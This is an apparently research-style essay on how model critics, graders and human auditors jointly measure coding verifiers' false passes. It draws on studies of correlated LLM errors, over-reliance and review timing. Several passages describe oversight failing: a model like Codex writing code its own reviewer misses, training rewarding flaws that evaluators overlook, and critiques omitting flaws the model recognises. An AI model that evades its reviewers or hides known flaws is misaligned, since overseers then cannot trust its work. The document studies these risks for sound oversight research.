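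Measuring a verifier's recall doesn't help much if the human labels used to measure it depend on the verifier. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended items matched entries in a catalogue, then compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. It counted 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. But the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges "anchors toward it". If labellers deferred to some wrong verdicts, the judge made more than 24 errors and the paper's correction for judge error is too small. The correction was also unusable where it relied on few labels. For one catalogue, the labels included only three items that didn't belong there, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

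### The argument against critiques, premise by premise

The case against giving auditors critiques has two premises:

- **Shared blind spots.** The critic tends to miss the faults that the verifier missed.
- **Less search.** Auditors search less where the critic is silent.

The conclusion is that a critique-assisted audit under-reports false passes. This could mean that the audit finds a smaller share of false passes than the auditor's general recall suggests, or that it finds fewer than an unaided audit would. The two claims need different premises. Here is the worked example with each premise switched on and off, keeping the critic's general recall at 58%:

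| Shared blind spots? | Recall on unflagged faults | Recall on all faults | Recall on false passes | Corrected estimate (truth 4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 50% | 76% | 76% | 4.5% |
| No | 30% | 68% | 68% | 4.5% |
| Yes | 50% | 76% | 60% | 3.5% |
| Yes | 30% | 68% | 44% | 2.9% |

If the critique and the verifier share blind spots, the audit is not independent of the verifier, even if the auditor searches as hard as ever. The auditor accepts most of the critique's flags but finds only half of the errors it doesn't flag, and those unflagged errors include most of the verifier's false passes. Reduced search makes the bias worse. Without shared blind spots, reduced search doesn't harm independence, and the assisted auditor still does better than the unaided one. The critique is worse than no critique only when it shares the verifier's blind spots and the auditor also searches less.

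The shared-blind-spot premise is a claim about a particular critic and verifier, and it could well be false. If the verifier consists only of tests that happen to catch half of each kind of fault, there are 500 false passes and the critic's recall on them is still 58%. Adding a model grader with the critic's catch rates reduces the false passes to 210, but it also reduces the critic's recall on them to 21%. So a critic should be most useful for auditing tests, and least useful where a similar model has already checked the work. The `startswith()` case shows that this is only a tendency, since a critic can name a fault that a grader let through. The premise might also fail if the critic is a different model, though models from different developers often share errors.

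Improving the critic doesn't necessarily help the auditor. Suppose one new version catches 99% of model-easy faults instead of 90%, and another catches 19% of model-hard faults instead of 10%. The first has better general recall (63% compared with 62%), but the auditor finds only 45% of false passes with it, compared with 49% with the second. In a similar example from Strigini and colleagues, cutting a tool's failures tenfold on easy cases lowered the reader's overall failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut on the much rarer difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%. A developer who chooses a critic by its score on a general benchmark may therefore choose the one that helps the auditor less.

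On the premise about search, an audit needs recall on unflagged faults to stay above the break-even rate, and nobody appears to have measured whether it does with a current critic. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, reviewers found roughly one in seven of the issues GPT-4 missed. That is well below 38%, but some of those issues may have been hard for everyone. A critique could instead raise recall by reminding auditors of a kind of fault they had neglected. Withholding the model's conclusions may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, fact-checkers who saw the assistant's verdicts over-relied on it, while those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did not.

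Telling auditors to search first may not be enough to make an audit independent. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that mammogram readers who know that prompts are coming dismiss more doubtful cases on their first look because they expect the tool to catch any mistakes. Such a reader follows the procedure and never changes a decision because a prompt is missing, yet recalls fewer of the patients whose cancers the tool fails to mark.

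Even if both premises hold, the reported count could be right by accident if the auditor wrongly failed enough sound solutions to offset the missed faults. A developer can also legitimately avoid the conclusion by measuring recall directly on false passes. This requires finding a fair sample of false passes with a method that doesn't share the critic's blind spots, which is most of the work of an independent audit.

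### Which purposes need independence

A developer can repair a verifier without an independent audit. If a solution opens a forbidden file when given `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, the fault is real no matter who or what suggested that input. The developer can add a test, and that one example may catch every later solution with the same mistake. An audit's usefulness for repair depends on how many distinct, real faults the auditor confirms per hour. In the example, an auditor could check just the 90 flagged solutions and confirm 85.5 false passes on average, whereas an unaided auditor has to read all 9,420 passes to find 210.

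Estimating how often the verifier is wrong differs from finding its faults, because the estimate depends on the faults that the auditor didn't find. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly distinguish between achieving reliability and assessing it. Running several different versions of a program usually makes a system more reliable, even when their failures overlap. But an assessor can't calculate the system's reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates, because that assumes the versions fail independently. Similarly, a dependent audit still finds faults, but the developer can't use it to estimate how many remain without knowing how the audit depends on the verifier.

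The error could easily change a decision. If the developer trains only with verifiers whose false-pass rate is below 3%, this one would qualify on the assisted audit's estimate of 2.9%, although its true rate is 4.5%. The error can also reverse a comparison. A second verifier that caught 70% of both kinds of fault would be better, because it would let through 300 false passes instead of 420. But 180 of the 300 would be model-easy, and the assisted auditor is good at finding those. The assisted audit would find 203 false passes from the better verifier and 184.5 from the worse one, so a developer who compared the counts would keep the wrong verifier. The unaided auditor would find 150 and 210, and so rank them correctly.

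Developers who use one assisted audit for both purposes can misjudge their progress. Suppose a developer repairs the original verifier until it catches 99% of model-easy faults but no more model-hard ones than before. A second assisted audit would report 26% fewer false passes than the first, although the true number would have fallen by only 13%.

Using audit labels to correct the training reward, as Moya and colleagues propose, is closer to estimation than to repair. Using them to score a model grader is also closer to estimation, because a model's suggestions can inflate its own score, as they did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. As far as the researchers could tell, the participants in that experiment were paying attention. They failed 11.6% of the simple checks of understanding, and having suggestions made no significant difference to that rate. A developer therefore can't show that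 an audit is independent by showing that the auditors stayed attentive.

### Whether higher recall is worth the dependence

An audit used for repair doesn't have to be independent to be better than an unaided one, provided the extra recall is on false passes. If the assisted auditor found 45% of unflagged faults instead of 30%, they would find 56% of the false passes, compared with the unaided auditor's 50%. The developer should then prefer the assisted audit, even though it would still be dependent on the verifier.

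The reply can also be right for estimation, because small audits have large sampling errors. If the aided auditor finds 95% of model-easy faults and 80% of model-hard ones, correcting their count by their overall recall of 89% gives a false-pass rate of 4.1%, about a third of a percentage point too low. With a sample of 500 passes, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The unaided auditor's estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 1.3 points because it rests on fewer faults. The dependent audit is therefore more accurate overall at this sample size. Even in a training run long enough to supply more passes, the unaided auditor would need a sample of roughly 3,600 to become more accurate, and few developers will pay for that many.

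In the main example, however, the assisted auditor's estimate is 1.6 points too low. That error is larger than the unaided auditor's standard error at 500 passes, and a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. A dependent audit is therefore acceptable only if the auditor's recall for model-hard faults is high enough, and this is where the two assisted auditors differ most (80% and 36.5%). A developer can't measure that recall by testing on faults in general, because a critic can raise the overall score a great deal by helping only with model-easy faults.

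A weaker checker can still improve accuracy if its errors differ from those of the model it checks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a model rated the accuracy of sentences correctly 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, however, the people were more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the model's 60.5%. Letting the people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

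## Why a critic and a verifier miss the same faults

Whether a critic helps with false passes depends on what it shares with the verifier. The two may run on the same model or on models trained on similar data. They may work from the same task description or reference answer. The critic may also depend on the verifier directly, because its prompt includes the verdict or its training labels came partly from the verifier. All of these leave the auditor with faulty solutions and unhelpful critiques, but each also produces distinct signs.

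### One model in both roles

A developer can prompt one model for a verdict and, separately, for a list of faults. If the model treats `startswith()` as a sound containment check under one prompt, it will probably do so under the other. Saunders and colleagues used one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and they expected the critic to have whatever knowledge of mistakes the writer had. By the same reasoning, any knowledge the writer lacks is also missing from the critic. According to McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of one partly trained model).

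Training a critic and a verifier separately doesn't remove the overlap in the faults they miss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two model graders trained from the same small model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

But a model doesn't miss all of its own mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 attempt 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed drafts and submitted a final program without running any code. GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems on its first attempt, and its own review fixed 21 of them, though some of these fixes may have been lucky second attempts rather than detected faults.

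An auditor can check for this route by running the critic several times. Its claims vary between runs, so a second critique often includes some that the first did not. If the auditor keeps finding a kind of fault that is missing from every critique, the omission is more likely due to the model than to chance.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

At OpenAI, the same model, Codex, writes and reviews code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI compares the two rates because a reviewer that misses its own model's mistakes should make less useful comments on that model's code. The rate was 7 points lower for Codex's code, which fits that concern, but the difference is small, and Trębacz concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective.

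Neither percentage measures how many faults the reviewer missed. A reviewer could find 90% of the faults in Codex's code, or 30%, and in either case have 46% of its comments acted on. The 36% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no corresponding figure for human-written pull requests.

OpenAI calls these comparisons proxies and says there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the model still checks code better than it writes it, or of whether it has learned to get around its own checks. A direct measurement would need a list of the faults the reviewer missed. The comparisons also have what OpenAI calls distribution bias. For instance, developers may give Codex different work from what they do themselves, and may care less about comments on code they didn't write.

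In a controlled test, OpenAI also measured how many known issues its current reviewer found when given less computation. The issues came from comments that an earlier review model had made and people had verified. Recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. Perhaps the model needs more computation to find its own kind of mistake, or perhaps Codex's mistakes are subtler. The test can't reveal faults that both reviewers miss, because it includes only issues the earlier model found.

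Trębacz warns that when the same model is both writer and reviewer, Codex may write code in ways that its reviewer doesn't catch. An auditor would then see fewer comments and more clean reviews over time, just as they would if the code were improving.

### Models from different developers

Using another company's model for the critic removes its most obvious link to the verifier, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about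 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even across companies.

Shared wrong answers matter because a model often judges an answer by working out its own. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts wrong answers it would have given too.

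A pass-or-fail verdict leaves only one way to be wrong about a faulty solution, so the useful question there is how often two checkers are wrong about the same solutions. A standard measure is error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both checkers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time would match in 82% of cases by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they match in 91%, $k$ is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap.

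Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to questions with several wrong answers and to the probabilities a model assigns to them. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. In a separate test, each of nine model graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation was 0.84 on average, and after allowing for the models' accuracy it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues didn't establish what causes the similarity, and the models in both studies are now old. But since both studies found more overlap among better models, there is little reason to expect newer models' mistakes to overlap less.

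Later work with newer models supports this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for several auditors with correlated errors, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

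These studies had models answer questions or grade answers, whereas a critic has to find faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also planted five errors in each. In one pairing, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both:

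| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |

GPT-5.4 missed 38% of the errors that Claude caught and 69% of those that Claude missed. If Claude were the verifier and GPT-5.4 the critic, the critic would fail the test for independence by a wide margin, even though it comes from another company. It would still be useful, because it would find 29 errors that the verifier missed.

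Those counts need some caution because Song is the sole author of an unreviewed paper, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors without a manual check. The program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the error descriptions were in Korean. The wider pattern is still plausible, since two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while Claude and another company's model shared 37% to 46%.

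Reviewers from all three companies in the experiment were weak at finding missing functionality. They found only 14% to 21% of these errors, compared with 35% to 58% of factual errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also analyses how model reviewers' wrong acceptances concentrate on particular types of bug.

When critics from two companies both find no faults, an auditor may count that as two independent opinions. In Kohli's main experiment, nine models were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have all been wrong together.

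### The same instructions, reference answer or verdict

Even very different models will miss the same faults if they receive the same wrong information. Suppose the person who wrote the file-path task also wrote a reference solution that uses `startswith()`. The developer generates the expected test results by running the reference, so the tests pass only if the function opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt`. The grader and the critic both compare the model's solution with the reference and find no important difference. A better critic wouldn't help here, because the reference has the same fault.

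An auditor would see critiques that justify the solution by its resemblance to the reference. The fault would be easier to see in the rejected solutions, since a program that correctly refused `/safedir_private` would fail the tests. An incomplete task description has a similar effect. If it doesn't mention symlinks, the critic and the verifier may both ignore them, and the auditor has to decide what the task's author intended.

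The verdict can also influence the critic. A prompt might say that the solution passed every test and then ask for faults. In a pilot that Song describes, later stages of a review pipeline could read earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. The pilot comes from one of Song's earlier unreviewed reports, and Song doesn't rely on it, but a developer can easily test for the effect. The critic can review the same solutions with a prompt that says they passed, one that says they failed and one that gives no verdict. If its claims change with the verdict, they aren't based only on the code. Removing the verdict isn't enough if the prompt still says that the critic is auditing passes.

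### Labels that the verifier helped to make

A developer who wants thousands of labelled solutions to train a critic may take the labels from the verifier because they are free. Training then rewards the critic for flagging solutions the verifier rejected and penalises it for flagging solutions the verifier passed.

In the worked example on independence, the verifier passes 360 of the 400 solutions with model-hard faults. A critic trained on the verifier's verdicts would be penalised nine times out of ten for correctly flagging one of these solutions. It would learn not to flag them, even if its underlying model could recognise the faults.

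If the verifier also labelled the developer's test set, this critic would score very well on it, but an auditor would find that it flags hardly any of the verifier's passes. Human labels don't entirely solve the problem if the labellers saw the verifier's verdict or the critic's comments, because the verifier's mistakes could then re-enter the training data as human judgements.

CriticGPT's training relied mostly on planted bugs, which don't need a verifier to label them, so it avoided some of this problem. But this helps only with the kinds of bug that people thought to plant.

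### The faults that training leaves behind

Critiques can also change which faults a coding model produces, if the developer trains it on labels from people who read them. In the worked example, the assisted auditor catches 88.5% of model-easy faults and 36.5% of model-hard ones, while the unaided auditor catches half of each. Suppose the developer discards every solution that the auditors reject, trains the coding model to imitate the rest, and repeats the process. Assume also that the auditors reject no sound work and the model learns nothing else. The number of faults for every 9,000 sound solutions would then fall like this:

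| Training rounds | Faults left with unaided labels | Faults left with assisted labels | Share of the latter that are model-hard | Critic's recall on the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 58% |
| 1 | 500 | 323 | 79% | 27% |
| 2 | 250 | 169 | 95% | 14% |
| 3 | 125 | 103 | 99% | 11% |
| 4 | 63 | 65 | nearly 100% | 10% |

Training on assisted labels removes faults faster at first, but training on unaided labels catches up by the fourth round. After three rounds, about 102 model-hard faults remain with assisted labels, compared with 50 with unaided labels. The critic hasn't changed, but its recall has fallen from 58% to 11% because training has removed most of the faults it could find.

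The example may be too optimistic, because it assumes that training only removes faults. If a faulty solution is easier to write than a correct one and auditors usually accept both, reinforcement learning may make the faulty kind more common. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge the general risk, writing that critics may remove some human biases but that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] performance". The best test would be to train one coding model on assisted labels and another on unaided ones, then compare their code. McAleese and colleagues considered this test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

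An auditor who used the same critic after each round would see it flag fewer and fewer faults. In the example, this decline partly reflects real progress but overstates it, because the number of faults the critic could flag falls by 98% in three rounds, while the total number of faults falls by 90%.

### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state

A model whose critique reports no fault may still have information about one. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the model's critique of each answer. A person (or a program, on artificial tasks) judged how serious the flaws in the critiques were, and the answer with the less serious flaw was kept. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the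 model has information that its critiques leave out.

They found this for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. The gap for summaries stayed about the same as models got larger. For addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimates, so the gap depends on the task. Some of the gap may not reflect knowledge of specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to be flawed. The models are from 2022 and had no reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

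Given this finding, an empty critique is weak evidence that a solution is sound. The critic may have missed a fault, or recognised one without putting it into words, and the auditor can't tell which from the empty critique. The developer could learn more by also recording the model's estimate of how likely the solution is to be faulty. A high estimate with no stated fault would be a reason to examine the solution more closely.

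This also suggests that a critic may add little to a grader based on the same model. The grader's yes or no is an estimate of the first kind, and it was wrong in every false pass. The critic will probably miss the faults in those cases too if the task is one where critiques contain less information than estimates. But on tasks more like addition, having to name the wrong digit may reveal an error that a yes or no missed.

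### Changing the model, the tools or the evidence

The evidence is mixed on whether using a critic from another model family helps. In the programming-contest experiment, Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures, while GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of them itself. But Claude also solved far more of the problems alone (91%, compared with 72%), so the improvement could come from its greater ability and not from its being a different model. Xiang and colleagues found no benefit when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's ten failures, the same number that Claude fixed by reviewing itself, and broke 13 of Claude's working solutions.

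Song has the same difficulty separating ability from difference. On the 29 items with complete results, a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 82 of 145 errors, while two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 9% of the false positives from reviewers of other families seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

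*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a second-stage checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the first judge than one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended not to reach a verdict with one that usually did made more difference than changing family. This observation comes from only six set-ups, but it supports choosing a critic for how its errors differ from the verifier's rather than for its family.

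Developers who use several critics shouldn't have them vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the study concludes that no way of combining the votes would recover the answer without outside information. An auditor is in a better position because they can often test a claim about code. If one critic out of 15 mentions `/safedir_private`, the auditor can try it and ignore the other 14. However, keeping every critic's claims gives the auditor a longer list with more spurious claims.

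A critic that runs code adds evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But the critic still has to think of an input like `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, and it may not do so if it shares the grader's blind spot. Running the verifier's existing tests again adds nothing. A program that generates many directory names would help more, because it could produce a name like `/safedir_private` by chance. Code execution improved OpenAI's reviewer, but the published results don't show how many of the extra findings were faults that a verifier had missed.

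Different evidence can help even when the critic and the grader are the same model. If the critic receives a list of the server's directories that includes `/safedir_private`, it may notice a problem it would never have found from the code and the task description. The extra material has to be relevant to what the verifier lacked. Withholding information is less promising. When Song removed the original request from the prompt, scores combining precision and recall rose by 2 to 3 points for the two weaker reviewers but didn't improve for the strongest. Song didn't test these changes for significance, and the gain for the weakest reviewer depended on how failed sessions were scored.

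### Blind spots that people share with models

People also miss many of the faults that models miss, so removing the critique doesn't guarantee independence. Mammogram readers tended to overlook the same cancers as the detection tool even when they worked without it. Training may increase this overlap for language models. It rewards faults that human raters overlook, and Saunders and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write answers that look good to evaluators but are systematically flawed. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

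People seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli puts the effective number of independent judges at 4.0 to 5.8 for people on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The study therefore can't show how often people and models are wrong together.

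To see how much the objection matters in the worked example, suppose the unaided auditor finds 60% of model-easy faults and 35% of model-hard ones, which is still 50% overall. As before, the assisted auditor accepts 95% of the critic's correct flags and searches two fifths less effectively where the critic flags nothing.

| Do people find model-hard faults harder? | Auditor | Recall on false passes | Corrected estimate (truth 4.5%) |
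|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unaided | 50% | 4.5% |
| No | Assisted | 44% | 2.9% |
| Yes | Unaided | 39% | 3.4% |
| Yes | Assisted | 37% | 2.5% |

If people share some of the critic's and verifier's blind spots, auditors with and without critiques find almost the same number of false passes, because working unaided gives less of an advantage. This is a good reply to anyone who opposes using critiques to find faults to repair. It is a weaker reply when the aim is to estimate the number of false passes, because both estimates are too low and the assisted auditor's remains less accurate.

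## What to show the auditor, and when

A developer can show the auditor all of a critique, parts of it, or none of it. A critique of the `startswith()` solution could contain four parts. The evidence is that the function opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt`. The reasoning is that `startswith()` compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends. The judgement is that the solution is faulty, and the critic may add a confidence figure, such as 85%. The developer can show the chosen parts before the search, on request during it, or after the auditor has recorded a verdict.

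Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, is the most thorough test of what to show human reviewers. It compared people who saw different parts of the same model's output, which no published study of code review appears to have done.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. A fine-tuned Gemini model then checked the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this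 verdict as the model's confidence.

The model was right 87.7% of the time overall, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided crowdworkers and either 80.6% (main text) or 84.7% (appendix) for their majority vote. But it was less accurate than the crowdworkers on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could still help people on those.

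They recruited from the same pool of crowdworkers and formed ten separate groups of about 72, spreading those who had already rated sentences without help evenly across the groups. One group worked without help and eight saw different selections from the model's output. The last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. Raters with help also read several warnings that it might mislead them. These are the individual accuracies on the 280 sentences for five of the groups:

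| What raters saw | All 280 | Model's verdict was right | Model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% isn't a published figure. It follows from the other two in its row if raters judged all 280 sentences about equally often.

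The last column shows over-reliance, which means accepting the assistant's judgement when the person alone would have done better. Raters who saw the reasoning and judgements gained about 15 points when the model was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the confidence figure didn't prevent over-reliance, and raters who saw only a judgement and a confidence figure also relied on the model too much. Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall.

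Showing auditors only the model's judgement, without reasons or confidence, hasn't been shown to be safe. When the model was wrong, raters who saw only its judgement did somewhat worse than unaided raters, though the over-reliance wasn't statistically significant. Raters who saw reasoning without a judgement also did somewhat worse, and at least one of these two results came close to significance.

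### Why quotations misled people less

A rater who sees only a quotation has to decide whether it supports the sentence. Reasoning already includes that judgment, so the rater can agree quickly but has to go back to the sources to disagree. The researchers similarly suggest that showing evidence without conclusions pushes people to think for themselves. Raters took longer with any form of help than with none, and longest with search results alone.

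The assistant's confidence figure should have made raters less willing to defer to it. The assistant described a confidence of 65% as "low", so the 280 sentences presumably all had that label, and the figure was fairly well calibrated. A rater who was right 67% of the time alone had little reason to defer to an assistant with a stated confidence of 60%. But raters may not have known their own accuracy, and without it they couldn't use the assistant's figure to decide whether to trust its judgment over their own.

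Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences the model got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the reasoning and judgements still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus, so over-reliance isn't only due to a lack of effort.

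The researchers acknowledge a limitation in the result for quotations. They sorted the sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, but when the verdict was wrong, the model may still have found good sources and misread them. The study therefore shows that people can use evidence well when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it, but not that they can resist evidence that is itself misleading or one-sided.

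Debate avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the model was right. It gave raters twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored it.

### How routing plus evidence reached 91.3%

In a further round, 264 people rated the 280 low-confidence sentences with the help of search results and quotations, and each sentence received more ratings than before. Their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the model's own verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated the low-confidence sentences. Evidence therefore improved accuracy by 13 points on about 15% of the sentences, or 2 points overall.

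Some of those 2 points probably came from practice, because the researchers opened this round to people who had taken part before but compared them with raters from the first round. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported accuracy.

In a third wave of experiments, practice raised unaided individuals' accuracy on all sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, while showing people the full output with its confidence figure reduced accuracy on those 280 sentences to 70.0%. Routing achieved 90.3% accuracy with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence.

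The most likely reason is that practised raters could find good sources without the assistant, while its wrong judgements remained as persuasive as before. Some may have learned from the assistant, because people could take part in more than one experiment. Programmers who audit code for a living are probably more like the practised raters than the earlier ones, so a developer should expect evidence to help them less than it helped the earlier raters. A developer who tests a form of help on new auditors should test it again after a few months.

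Routing can't replace an audit. The published rates imply that the model was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, while people with evidence were wrong on about 43 of the 280 they received, so about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences no person would check. A verifier's confident mistakes are a large part of what an audit must estimate, so the auditors need a random sample of passes, including confident ones. The developer can still use a model's confidence to choose extra solutions for inspection, without showing the auditor that figure.

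### The nearest thing to a quotation in code

For a program, the closest equivalent to bare evidence is a failing test or a trace, which is a record of what the program did. If the file-path function is called `open_file`, the auditor could see this:

```python
open_file("/safedir/report.txt")          # file returned
open_file("/etc/passwd")                  # refused
open_file("/safedir_private/keys.txt")    # file returned
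```

An auditor who knows the task can see from the third line that the solution is faulty, and can run the program again to check. A reproducible run shows what the program does, so it is stronger evidence than most quotations, which may come from a web page that is wrong. A trace like this is also more neutral than a failing test, because a test's expected result is somebody's judgement of what the program should do, and that judgement can be mistaken.

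Choosing which inputs to show still involves judgement. In the fact-checking study, raters received search results for every sentence, whether or not the model rated it accurate. If a critic shows a trace only when it detects a likely fault, the auditor can still infer its verdict, and may search less when there is no trace. The developer could reduce this problem by showing a fixed number of inputs and their results for every solution, for example ten, including inputs that the program handled correctly. But ten unremarkable results could also reassure an auditor about code that fails on other inputs.

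The critic may have to explain some faults in words because they have no short trace, such as a memory leak over several days or a missing feature that the task only implied. The auditors' job also differs from that of the fact-checkers, who spent around four minutes on each sentence. When auditors read code for fifty minutes, there is far more that the evidence doesn't cover, so showing them only the evidence might reduce over-reliance on the critic's claims but still influence where they look.

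### Critique first or critique on request

In a field experiment at WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten developers each review two real pull requests from the company. For one, an assistant using OpenAI's o4-mini gave a summary and a list of possible problems before the review began, while for the other it answered only when asked. The researchers included the second mode partly because *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* had found that developers concentrate on the lines a supplied review mentions.

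The developers generally preferred to get the assistant's help first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Those are also the changes where a reviewer is least likely to notice what the assistant missed. One developer expected to get "a bit colored" by the suggestions and miss something else as a result, and proposed a third order, in which the reviewer looks for problems alone and then asks the assistant whether there are any more. Another thought getting help first would most benefit reviewers who usually skim a change and approve it. That seems right, because those reviewers do little searching of their own for the suggestions to disrupt.

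These are opinions from interviews and observation. The researchers didn't count how many faults the developers found, so the experiment can't show which timing worked better.

If auditors get help only on request, they will ask when they are unsure, so the solutions they judge alone will tend to be the easier ones. A developer who measured unaided recall on those solutions would overestimate it for the rest. The developer could treat everything an auditor writes before asking the first question as an unaided record, provided the software logs when the auditor writes and when they ask. That record would be short for auditors who ask early.

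### Experiments that change only the order

No controlled experiment in code review appears to compare showing reviewers a critique before they search the code with showing it afterward. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends using an automated review only after inspecting the code by hand, but didn't test that order. The closest experiments come from medicine.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

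| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after provisional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged abnormalities that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only abnormalities on which experts seldom disagree. They fit the pattern expected from over-reliance, but the 4-point difference in the final row is smaller than its standard error. The evidence that the order changed people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it changed their accuracy. The tool flagged an abnormality when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 48% of abnormalities just above that level and 20% of those just below it, compared with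 40% and 25% for those who answered first. Seeing the AI early made little difference to critical abnormalities, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with those.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Judging by the published accuracy and agreement rates, the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Answering first protected the radiologists' own judgement, but they also rejected many correct answers from the AI.

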